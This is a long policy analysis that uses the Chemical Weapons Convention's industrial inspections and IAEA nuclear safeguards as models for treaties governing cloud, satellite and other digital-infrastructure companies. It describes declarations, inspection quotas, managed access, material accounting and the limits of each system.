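# Arms-control and nonproliferation treaties as models for governing technology companies that run critical digital infrastructure

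## The proposal, and how a treaty reaches a private company

Arms-control treaties are agreements between states that limit the making, holding or use of weapons. Nonproliferation treaties aim to stop more states or groups from acquiring a weapon or the technology behind it. Under some of these treaties, international inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants and companies that handle uranium. A few researchers now propose similar treaties for the companies that run critical digital infrastructure, meaning the satellites, cloud services, cables, networks and data centres whose failure would disable essential services. Private firms own and operate most of this infrastructure, and states depend on it to keep records, provide public services and fight wars.

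One such proposal came in February 2025 from Jarnecki and Mott, two research fellows at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. In *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2025), they argue that the largest technology companies have the influence of states without the corresponding duties. The companies already answer to shareholders, national regulators and international standards, but these arrangements protect investors and customers, and Jarnecki and Mott want the companies to answer to the wider public as well. Their essay came out of *Cyber Statecraft in an Era of Systemic Competition*, a RUSI research project with King's College London and the University of Bath whose sponsors include the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

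Jarnecki and Mott offer three routes. The first is membership of international organisations. The United Nations could give the companies observer status, and specialised bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecoms standards, could let them vote on standards or the choice of leaders. The companies would then be subject to the mechanisms that members already use to hold one another to account. The second route is new multilateral treaties and tougher national legislation. They see the European Union's Digital Markets Act and Cyber Resilience Act as broadly this approach, and mention the complaint that both are industrial policy in disguise. The third route is for companies to publish reports on their international conduct, much like the environmental and social statements that firms issue now. These reports would review the past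 year and set out the companies' plans and partnerships.

The authors do not expect much to come of the proposal. "In all likelihood, the status quo will persist," they write. Governments that agree with them have little attention for it during a trade war between the United States and China, and some may use accountability as a pretext for promoting their own national champions. The authors also keep their expectations low because of earlier efforts to bring the companies into counter-terrorism forums at the United Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

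Jarnecki and Mott devote one sentence of their essay to the treaty idea. They suggest that agreements "akin to those governing arms control or nuclear proliferation" could set controls on the companies' operations in areas such as global digital infrastructure, and they correctly add that the existing agreements already involve some oversight of private firms. But they don't say what the controls would forbid, who would check compliance, or which states would have to sign. Answering those questions requires looking at how the existing treaties work.

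### Which companies, and why their decisions matter to states

Jarnecki and Mott use "Big Tech" to mean the multinationals that make, own and operate the systems and physical equipment of cyberspace. These include cloud providers, satellite operators and the owners of undersea cables, and a handful of firms dominate several of these markets. Amazon took 26 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to industry figures in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Their combined share was 61 percent, down slightly from the 63 percent that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported a year earlier, while the market grew by more than half.

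Satellite ownership is more concentrated. Of the 15,711 satellites working in June 2026, just under 66 percent belonged to Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX, according to Space Daily's *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth* (2026). SpaceX has also launched more satellites than everyone else combined, as Wall reported in *Launch monster* (2026).

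These firms are a matter for treaties because governments worry that the firms can refuse them, not just because of their size. *Non-State Entities and National Security* (Kris, 2026) traces this power to a change in what armies and intelligence services buy. They used to buy equipment, which they then owned. Now they subscribe to services that the provider runs from day to day and can restrict. Incentives have also changed, because a traditional defence contractor earned its money from the US government and the foreign militaries that Washington approved, whereas Microsoft or Amazon earns much of its revenue from civilian and foreign customers and can afford to refuse a ministry. Kris's examples include Microsoft's blocking of Israeli surveillance in Gaza. The best-known case is Ukraine, where Elon Musk supplied Starlink within days of Russia's 2022 invasion and later declined to provide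 it for a drone mission, as Csernatoni recounts in *Corporate Geopolitics* (2025).

Whether such a refusal is a problem depends on who refuses and what they refuse to do. But Kris's objection, that company officers do not answer to voters, applies even to admirable refusals. He is just as worried about the opposite trend, in which governments use intimidation or money to take control of the firms and so gain power over private life. A treaty that only increased state control over the companies would ease the first worry but make the second worse.

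### Bans, limits and rules on use

"Arms control" covers several quite different kinds of agreement. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts nonproliferation as one of them. Its purpose sets it apart. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to keep the technology behind the weapon from spreading, and it leaves five recognised nuclear powers with their arsenals. Other agreements concern what a state may do with a weapon it already knows how to make:

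- A ban forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon at all. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions work this way.
- A numerical limit lets states keep the weapon up to a ceiling. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the signatories' battleship fleets.
- A rule on use leaves the weapon in the armoury and restricts how soldiers may employ it. A Hague declaration of 1899 keeps expanding bullets out of war, although police forces still fire them.

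States rarely achieve arms control, CNAS notes, because they need it most when they trust each other least. It is more likely to succeed when the line between permitted and forbidden is simple, when states are able to comply and to check on one another, and when few states need to agree. Checking is also risky, since the openness that reassures a rival also shows the rival where a state's defences are weak.

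Digital infrastructure fits these categories unevenly. Like many industrial chemicals, a data centre is dual-use because it has both peaceful purposes and military or harmful ones, often at the same time. Arms control usually aims to reduce the amount of something or the number of parties that hold it, but states mostly want satellites and cloud services to exist and keep working. An outright ban, the simplest arms-control measure, is therefore of little help.

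### From the treaty to the factory gate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states renounced chemical arms, shows how an agreement between governments comes to bind a private company. A government that accepts the treaty becomes a state party, legally bound by it. Under Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *National Implementation Measures*, each state party must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. It must back the prohibition with criminal penalties.

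The state then passes an implementing law, which turns the treaty duty into a duty of the company. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, explains that this step is so important because the inspections are intrusive and cover private chemical enterprises as well as government sites. Each state must also name a National Authority, an office that connects the OPCW with industry and other government departments. In a country with little chemical industry, this office may be one or two officials in a ministry.

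Next, the company has to report to its government, and an OPCW checklist for legislators specifies that national law must make this reporting mandatory. The state then makes a declaration, which is a report of activities or stocks that a treaty requires and that inspectors can check. The convention gives the duty of annual declarations to "each State Party", in the article that the OPCW quotes in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply the information and to let OPCW inspectors in. Britain's National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, and the country had five inspections in 2025, three of them at industrial plants, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for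 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

Those were routine inspections, which are scheduled or randomly selected visits to declared sites and imply no accusation. The convention also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one state party demands because it suspects another of a violation. To make both kinds tolerable to businesses, inspectors work under managed access, a set of rules that lets them check a site while the operator shields secrets unrelated to compliance. Gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep to a treaty is called verification. The equivalent system in the nuclear field is called safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to account for nuclear material and inspect the places that hold it.

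The inspectors' findings go to the states, which then respond. Under Article XII, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW's Executive Council can ask a state to put matters right. If the state doesn't do so in time, the conference of all parties may suspend its rights under the convention. The conference may recommend collective measures for serious damage to the treaty's purpose, and it must take the gravest cases to the United Nations. Syria lost its rights in April 2021 and got them back on 9 July 2026, as Abdulghany describes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. All these sanctions fall on governments. A company that breaks the rules can be prosecuted only by its own country, which might not act.

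The treaty therefore depends on national law to reach companies, and even for this convention those laws are incomplete. The convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 states parties. By July 2025, 166 of them had reported an implementing law, and 130 had one covering all the basic measures, such as definitions, prohibitions and penalties, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The remaining 27 parties had no law or had reported none, and only nine of them answered that year's request for an update. These figures are self-reported by governments. Many of the countries with missing or incomplete laws may have little chemical industry to regulate, so the gap may matter less than it appears to. Still, it remains after 28 years, even though the convention has nearly universal membership and a staff whose job includes helping governments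 draft the laws.

### Why companies do not sign, and what happens when the home state will not act

With few exceptions, international law regulates corporations indirectly, by requiring states to make and enforce rules for them, as Vázquez (2005) explains in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*. A treaty would therefore normally bind the states that regulate Amazon or SpaceX, not the companies themselves. The few norms that bind private actors directly mainly concern war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. Some scholars want many more of these norms, but Vázquez thinks their arguments overlook important parts of the problem.

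Treaties reach companies through states because states have the police, the courts and the power to license or close a plant, and an international secretariat has none of these. Attempts to bypass the state have also fared badly. A United Nations working group drafted human-rights duties for companies in 2003, but the draft never gained legal force. A later effort in the UN Human Rights Council aims to produce a binding instrument on companies' liability, but theses published on the site Conflict of Laws in 2020 called it "fairly uncertain" that the text would ever become law.

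The weak point is therefore the home state, whose law governs the company and where the company usually has its headquarters. If that state stays out of the treaty, neither it nor the company has any obligations under it. If it joins but passes no law, it is in breach, and the other parties can censure it or suspend its rights, but the company can carry on as before. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on a similar problem with weapons bans, which are hard to call a success when most of the world ratifies them but the states that make or use the weapon do not. The three largest cloud providers and the largest satellite operator are all American, so a treaty on cloud and satellite services could achieve a good deal with few members if the United States were one of them. Without the United States, every other country could sign with little effect on those four companies at home.

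Washington might not want to join. Kris describes new American procurement rules that require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of what the government buys, which prevents them from setting their own limits. A government trying to free itself from its suppliers' restrictions may also be reluctant to accept restrictions agreed with other countries.

Other states have some leverage over a foreign company that does business on their territory. The chemical convention applies first by territory, so a state must regulate the companies operating within its jurisdiction, wherever they are headquartered. If the same rule applied to the cloud, every country with a data centre would help regulate it, while satellites, which are outside any state's territory, would be left to the home state. Governments can also act without a treaty. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) lists export controls,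 digital taxes, rules that keep data within national borders and bans on foreign platforms. He argues that states resort to these measures because the postwar trade order was meant to discipline states rather than firms. The measures are powerful, but each government uses them for its own purposes, without common inspectors or shared evidence.

### What a treaty might limit

A treaty could ban or cap what a company builds or holds. This approach suits things that inspectors can count or weigh, such as drums of a chemical or kilograms of uranium. The nearest digital equivalent is compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The chips that supply it are housed in buildings that inspectors could locate. Satellites can also be counted, but knowing how many a company has is little help in predicting how it will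 treat a customer in wartime.

A treaty could instead limit whom the company sells to. Nonproliferation regimes routinely do this through export licensing, under which a firm may make a product but needs permission to ship it to certain buyers. Such limits are most effective when few companies supply the product. Weymouth reports that Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, the chips on which most AI runs, so a rule binding Nvidia's sales would cover nearly the whole market. Licences are less effective for software because buyers can copy it and send it on.

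A treaty could instead limit when a company provides or withdraws a service. This was the issue in the Ukrainian episode, and it is where the weapons treaties offer the least guidance. A rule on use binds the army that fires the weapon, but a cloud or satellite provider only supplies a service and may not know what its customer is doing with it. The treaty might require a company to keep a hospital network connected, or to cut off a force that is attacking one. With no stockpile to inspect, the evidence would lie in contracts, access logs and decisions that someone may have made in an afternoon. An inspector who arrived months later could establish who switched the service off but could not undo the harm. More modestly, Csernatoni proposes that governments and companies settle in advance what each expects about providing or withdrawing critical services in a crisis, and that international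 norms define what providers owe in time of war.

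## The Chemical Weapons Convention: routine inspection of private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention fits Jarnecki and Mott's remark that existing treaties already involve some oversight of private firms. Inspectors made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries between April 1997, when the convention took effect, and August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference on the Middle East. Most of these sites belong to ordinary businesses that make products such as pesticides, dyes, plastics ingredients and medicines, and the inspectors check that the plants make nothing else.

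### The ban and the four categories of plant

States parties may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own. The convention defines these weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as farming, medicine or manufacturing, and has an amount that fits that use. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but not in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons that chemists have yet to invent.

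But inspectors can't see intentions, and they can't visit everyone who owns a toxic chemical. The convention therefore ranks chemicals in three lists, called schedules, by weighing their usefulness for weapons against their usefulness in commerce. A fourth category covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but have equipment that might be able to make them. These plants produce discrete organic chemicals, a class that includes nearly all carbon compounds. The table combines the treaty's main thresholds with inspection figures for 2024 from the OPCW (2025).

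| Category | Chemicals | Annual amount that triggers a site declaration | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or no peaceful use: sarin, mustard gas | Almost any production; research laboratories making under 100 grams are exempt | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Some legitimate uses, modest commercial volumes: thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient and a precursor of mustard gas | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 42 | 18 |
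| Schedule 3 | Large commercial volumes: phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted discrete organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 137 | 8 |

The threshold is lower for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because these elements are used in chemical weapons. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, sarin also contains fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. A factory that handles these elements in bulk, for instance to make insecticides, may have the corrosion-resistant vessels and trained staff that a weapons programme would need. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt. Even so, the fourth category is so broad that it accounted for more than two-thirds of industry inspections in 2024.

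### One British plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a company in England makes 400 tonnes a year of a weedkiller ingredient that contains phosphorus. The ingredient isn't on any of the schedules, but the output is well above both thresholds for the fourth category, so the Chemical Weapons Act requires the company to report it.

After the year ends, the company enters its figures in a secure online database run by the National Authority. The authority compiles the national declaration, which must reach the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that Britain filed its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025. Of the 90 states with something to declare for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, according to the OPCW, and Kuwait's declaration arrived 364 days late.

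The company discloses little at this stage. For a plant in the fourth category, the convention's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed inspection rules, requires the site's name and location, its main activities, the approximate number of production units and the output within broad ranges. The company does not have to name its weedkiller ingredient. A Schedule 2 site must identify its chemicals, give their quantities and forecast the coming year's activities.

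Most of the roughly 350 organisations that deal with the British authority will never be inspected. In 2025 the largest group, 253 organisations, only supplied figures for national totals, which cover trade and small-scale work with Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. Another 66 declared discrete organic chemicals, as the weedkiller company would, down from 153 in 1998. Nine declared Schedule 2 activities, and none declared Schedule 3 production.

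The OPCW's staff in The Hague choose which plants to visit. For the fourth category, they draw sites at random, with weights that spread the visits across regions and reflect what the staff know about each site. The annex caps each country's combined inspections of Schedule 3 and fourth-category plants at three a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. Britain's cap is about six, which is how many inspections it received in 2024.

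If the weedkiller plant is drawn, the government gets at least 120 hours' notice. For Schedule 2 plants the notice is 48 hours, according to what India's National Authority, the NACWC, tells companies there. Officials from the National Authority accompany the inspectors throughout. In India, an advance party of these escorts helps plant staff prepare the opening briefing, and the NACWC has written a training manual for the job.

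The briefing may last no more than three hours and the whole inspection no more than 24, unless both sides agree to extend it. A Schedule 2 inspection can last 96 hours. At the weedkiller plant, inspectors tour the production units and look at things like storage tanks, pipework and waste treatment. They check whether the equipment suits the declared activity and whether there is any sign of a Schedule 1 chemical, especially of its production. A manager who fears for a trade secret can use managed access, for example by covering a control panel or keeping a recipe out of view, but should then offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

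Sometimes the team also takes samples and analyses them on site. One British inspection in this category included sampling in each of 2024 and 2025. The inspectors' instruments separate a mixture into its components and compare them with a library of known compounds. Operators can restrict the software to report only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention, which leaves the rest of the company's formula unidentified.

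The OPCW classifies the information that inspectors bring back, and a special commission can settle disputes over leaks. The organisation's public reports still refer to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that government asked it to.

The inspectors hand over preliminary findings within a day of finishing. They then have ten days to write a factual report and send it to the government. The report and the government's comments then go to the OPCW's director-general. If something remains unresolved, the OPCW takes it up with the government, which deals with the company. None of the five British inspections in 2025 left an open issue. Three were at private plants and two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, where one team checked the small facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals and another checked the site for old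 chemical weapons.

### How many plants the inspectors reach

Inspectors visited British plants making discrete organic chemicals 40 times in the ten years to 2025. An average of 77 organisations a year declared such production. If each had a single site, a plant would be inspected about once every 19 years on average, although the pandemic reduced the number of inspections in several of those years.

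The odds of inspection are similar worldwide. OPCW counts over the past decade have put the number of industrial sites open to inspection at a little under 5,000, so 200 visits a year reach about 4 percent of them. Inspectors visit Schedule 2 plants more often. Countries with large industries receive fewer inspections relative to their number of plants, partly because of the cap. According to the NACWC, India declared 679 chemical production sites for 2024 and had 14 inspections that year.

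The number of inspections has also fallen. States approved 241 industry inspections for 2016, according to an earlier OPCW budget decision, and 241 remained the normal figure until the COVID-19 pandemic. For 2024 and 2025, they approved only 200 a year, a cut of 17 percent (OPCW 2023). They called the reduction temporary and expected to return to 241 in 2026. Instead, the next budget, published in November 2025, provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, and the money for 2027 is provisional (OPCW 2025).

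Neither budget decision gives a reason for the lower number, but both show an organisation short of cash. The 2023 decision mentions severe inflation, and each calls on 32 member states to pay their overdue contributions. India objected to the figure of 210, arguing in *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, that the existing budget ceiling could accommodate 241 visits. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* called industry verification "a cornerstone of the Convention" and welcomed the planned recovery in 2027. Both governments wanted more inspections even though their own companies receive them, which suggests that the visits are not much of a burden.

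The OPCW's budget for 2026 is about €83 million, of which €33 million is for all verification. That is very little for a worldwide inspectorate, but states still cut the inspections.

### Why the chemical industry helped to write the rules

The main trade association of the American chemical industry spent more than a decade helping to design the convention, even though the treaty would send foreign inspectors into private plants. Experts from the association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, advised the American negotiators in Geneva on how plants work and what records they keep. In September 1989 industry representatives from many countries met government officials in Canberra and publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons.

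From the late 1980s, companies also let their governments hold trial inspections at chemical plants, including American ones. The negotiating states wanted to find out what inspectors would need to see and what a company would lose by showing it. British officials ran practice challenge inspections at military sites, which contributed much to the idea of managed access. By the time negotiators settled the text in 1992, companies had a fair idea of what an inspection would involve, and the drafters knew which demands were impractical.

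Concern for its reputation was probably one of the industry's motives. A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and during the Iran–Iraq war journalists and customs investigators traced weapons ingredients to Western suppliers. Alcolac, a Baltimore company, pleaded guilty in 1989 to illegally exporting thiodiglycol. The industry had good reason to want its business clearly separated from gas warfare. It also expected some kind of treaty, and companies that helped draft it could influence the thresholds and the secrecy rules.

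Trade gave the companies a more immediate reason to want ratification. The convention forbids its members to trade in Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries require assurances about their end use. If the United States had stayed out, these restrictions would have applied to its companies' trade with members. The association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales, which was only around 1 percent of the roughly $60 billion in chemicals that the United States then exported each year. The money mattered to the firms concerned, but it is unlikely to explain the whole industry's support.

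It would be easy to draw too cheerful a lesson from this.

Chemical companies gave up no business under the treaty because they did not sell the weapons it banned. Rules on when a cloud or satellite provider may withdraw its service, however, would govern the provider's main product. Support from one industry also does not guarantee support from related ones. American pharmaceutical companies later opposed inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

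### Warrants, Senate conditions and the Bond case

The US Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Opponents had warned of industrial espionage and unconstitutional searches. The trade association's support weakened the claim that the treaty would hurt business, but the Senate still attached 28 conditions to its approval.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. The Senate applied the same principle to treaty inspectors. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant by showing a judge that the site falls under the convention and that the OPCW selected it by the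 proper procedure. It needs no evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection without consent, the government needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

The administrative warrant is a modest obstacle, since a declared site chosen by a neutral method should normally qualify. The criminal warrant is a larger obstacle because a foreign government may base its suspicion on intelligence that it won't show to an American judge, and the search might then never take place. The convention partly addresses this problem by letting states take account of their constitutional rules on searches when they grant access, but it still calls on them to answer the suspicion some other way.

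Two further restrictions have less to do with constitutional rights. The Senate barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, and the implementing law of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives states no such general right of refusal, and other governments could copy the American example. The law also lets companies seek compensation from the US government if an OPCW employee causes them a loss, for instance by disclosing trade secrets. The law came 18 months after ratification, and American industrial plants received their first inspections only in 2000.

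*Bond v. United States* (2014) tested how far the implementing law reaches. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant. She spread two toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the implementing law, whose definition of a chemical weapon closely follows the treaty's and on its face covers any toxic chemical used to cause harm.

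All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, for the majority, held that Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to turn a local assault, normally a matter for state police, into a federal chemical weapons crime. Justice Scalia thought the law plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional for that reason. The majority left open whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack.

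The ruling changed little for chemical companies, since it did not concern declarations or inspections, and Congress can regulate companies that trade across state lines without relying on a treaty. The same would be true of cloud and satellite firms. But the case shows that a national court can read an implementing law more narrowly than the treaty it copies almost word for word.

### The challenge inspection that no state has requested

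A challenge inspection can go to any place in a member state, declared or not, and the state cannot refuse it. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority. The state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. They then negotiate access at the edge of the site, and the state has up to 108 hours after their arrival in the country to let them inside.

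The OPCW confirmed in October 2025 that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, although its staff rehearse them regularly. The United States has for years publicly accused other members, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the convention. But a challenge is a formal accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used the delay to clean up, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it. The accuser may also face a retaliatory challenge at home.

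No member state has requested a challenge inspection in 28 years. Some supporters of the convention argue that the threat of one is enough to deter cheating, and they may be right, but a cheat might reasonably discount a power that has never been used. Each year without a request also makes the first one a more dramatic step. An inspection treaty for data centres that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden sites would have no successful example to follow in this convention.

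### What a routine visit can and cannot detect

At a declared plant, inspectors have a good chance of noticing a large mismatch between the declaration and the equipment. They would question unexplained containment or ventilation on a production line, and traces of a scheduled chemical can remain in pipes and waste after production stops. Because inspectors might visit, anyone misusing a commercial plant would have to deceive its workforce, the National Authority and perhaps a sampling team. No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme at a private plant. This could be because the system deters misuse, because nobody has tried it, or because inspectors have missed it.

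A 24-hour visit shows the state of a plant on that day. Many chemical plants make different products in batches, so a plant could make an illicit chemical and resume normal production long before the next inspection. Inspectors also do not measure every kilogram that enters and leaves, as nuclear accounting tries to do for uranium and plutonium. Because the industry handles some of these chemicals in thousands of tonnes, a small diversion would be hard to distinguish from ordinary losses.

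Small producers are outside the system. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought ingredients through front companies and made the agent at its own compound. The convention was not yet in force, but such a group would not have filed a declaration even if it had been. Police work, licences and controls on sales are more likely to catch groups like this. In Britain, anyone who wants to produce, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025.

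The lists also have gaps. Chlorine is on none of the schedules and is not a carbon compound, so chlorine plants fall outside all four categories, yet OPCW investigators found that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns. States added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The general ban had covered both weapons all along, but the lists determine which plants are routinely inspected.

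Syria shows how little inspectors can do about a government that lies in its declaration. It joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which it certified as complete in January 2016. But the OPCW could never verify that the declaration was accurate and complete, and concluded that the former authorities had continually tried to mislead it. The inspectors noticed the inconsistencies and pursued them for a decade, but they could not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them remained in power.

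The search became easier after Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024. By March 2026 the OPCW had listed more than 100 locations with possible links to the old programme and had visited about 20 of them, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared.

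## Nuclear safeguards: inspecting companies that handle uranium and plutonium

Nuclear inspectors come much closer than chemical inspectors to measuring everything that passes through a plant. The IAEA checks accounts of the uranium and plutonium in almost every country that has any, including some where private companies run the plants. People who want a new international inspectorate often cite the IAEA as the model, whether to oversee AI (an "IAEA for AI") or to establish who carried out a cyberattack.

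### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Five states keep their arsenals under it because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In exchange, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls on members to share the technology.

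States without nuclear weapons regularly complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not met their obligations under the treaty. The treaty also cannot bind states that refuse to join or decide to leave. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member may leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

West Germany and Japan also raised a commercial objection during the negotiations in the 1960s. Their nuclear industries hoped to compete abroad, and they worried that inspectors would interrupt production and leak secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American nuclear plants to inspection too, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. All five weapon states now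 have such voluntary agreements. The IAEA selects only a few of their plants, since it has little to gain from checking reactor fuel in a country that may legally build bombs. Cloud companies would probably raise the same objection to any treaty that exempted their American or Chinese competitors.

The IAEA's rules also protect businesses from its inspectors. Its 1968 safeguards document, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and to carry out no more inspections than it needs. Inspectors may not operate a plant's equipment or give orders to its staff. The agency cannot ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless the agency's board of governors explicitly decides to. The standard agreement for treaty members, from the early 1970s, contains similar protections.

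### Accounting for the material

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. An operator divides its plant into areas, measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one, and periodically measures everything in stock. The company reports the figures to its government, which sends them to the IAEA. Inspectors then audit the records and take measurements of their own. The gap between the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for:

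*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock*

The IAEA compares the result with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

The table shows a year at two hypothetical plants that handle plutonium. One makes fuel in small batches. The other is a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel and has about the capacity Japan planned for its plant at Rokkasho.

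| Plutonium, in kilograms | Small fuel plant | Large reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60 | 500 |
| Receipts | 200 | 8,000 |
| Shipments | 190 | 7,900 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 70 | 600 |
| Measured closing stock | 66 | 560 |
| Material unaccounted for | 4 | 40 |
| Typical measurement error (one standard deviation) | 1 | 80 |

The fuel plant is 4 kilograms short. That is only half a significant quantity, but it is four times the typical measurement error, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the inspectors would want another. The reprocessing plant is 40 kilograms short, enough for five bombs, but that is only half the typical error there, and an honest operator could report a shortfall that size in an ordinary year.

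The errors in the table are 0.5 percent of annual receipts at the fuel plant and 1 percent at the reprocessing plant, in line with the IAEA's benchmarks for such plants. If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss and accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years without a loss, the loss must be about 3.3 times the typical error. At the fuel plant, they could detect a loss of 3.3 kilograms, well below a significant quantity. At the reprocessing plant, the loss would have to reach about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Better instruments help, but even an error of 0.1 percent amounts to 8 kilograms when the plant handles 8 tonnes.

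Japan had this problem at its Tokai reprocessing plant. In 2003 the government disclosed that over 25 years the plant had recovered 206 kilograms, or about 3 percent, less plutonium than it should have. Officials later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms after revising their estimates of how much had gone into waste or decayed. There is no sign that anyone stole any of it, but inspectors could not have ruled out theft from the accounts alone.

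Inspectors therefore also rely on other evidence. Cameras record activity around stores and reactors, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. If neither shows a problem, inspectors can be confident that the material is still there without measuring it all again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Inspectors check most often on the material that is easiest to turn into a weapon. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) says its goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month.

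Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre in much the same way, but the chips' calculations produce no material to weigh.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Inspectors who check a state's nuclear accounts can verify only the material it has declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Earlier teams had not inspected those buildings because their routine access covered only agreed points in declared facilities.

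Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's board asked its director general to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, according to the IAEA (2013). In 1997 the board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it.

A state with a protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its exports of specialised equipment, and its research on subjects such as enrichment, even when that research involves no nuclear material. It must also report where companies make certain parts, including the rotor tubes of gas centrifuges, so a precision-engineering firm that has never handled uranium can appear in a nuclear declaration.

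Inspectors can ask to visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, the notice may be two hours or less. They can ask to visit a parts maker only to resolve a specific question or inconsistency, so the company does not face regular visits. Like a chemical plant, the company can ask for managed access to protect its trade secrets.

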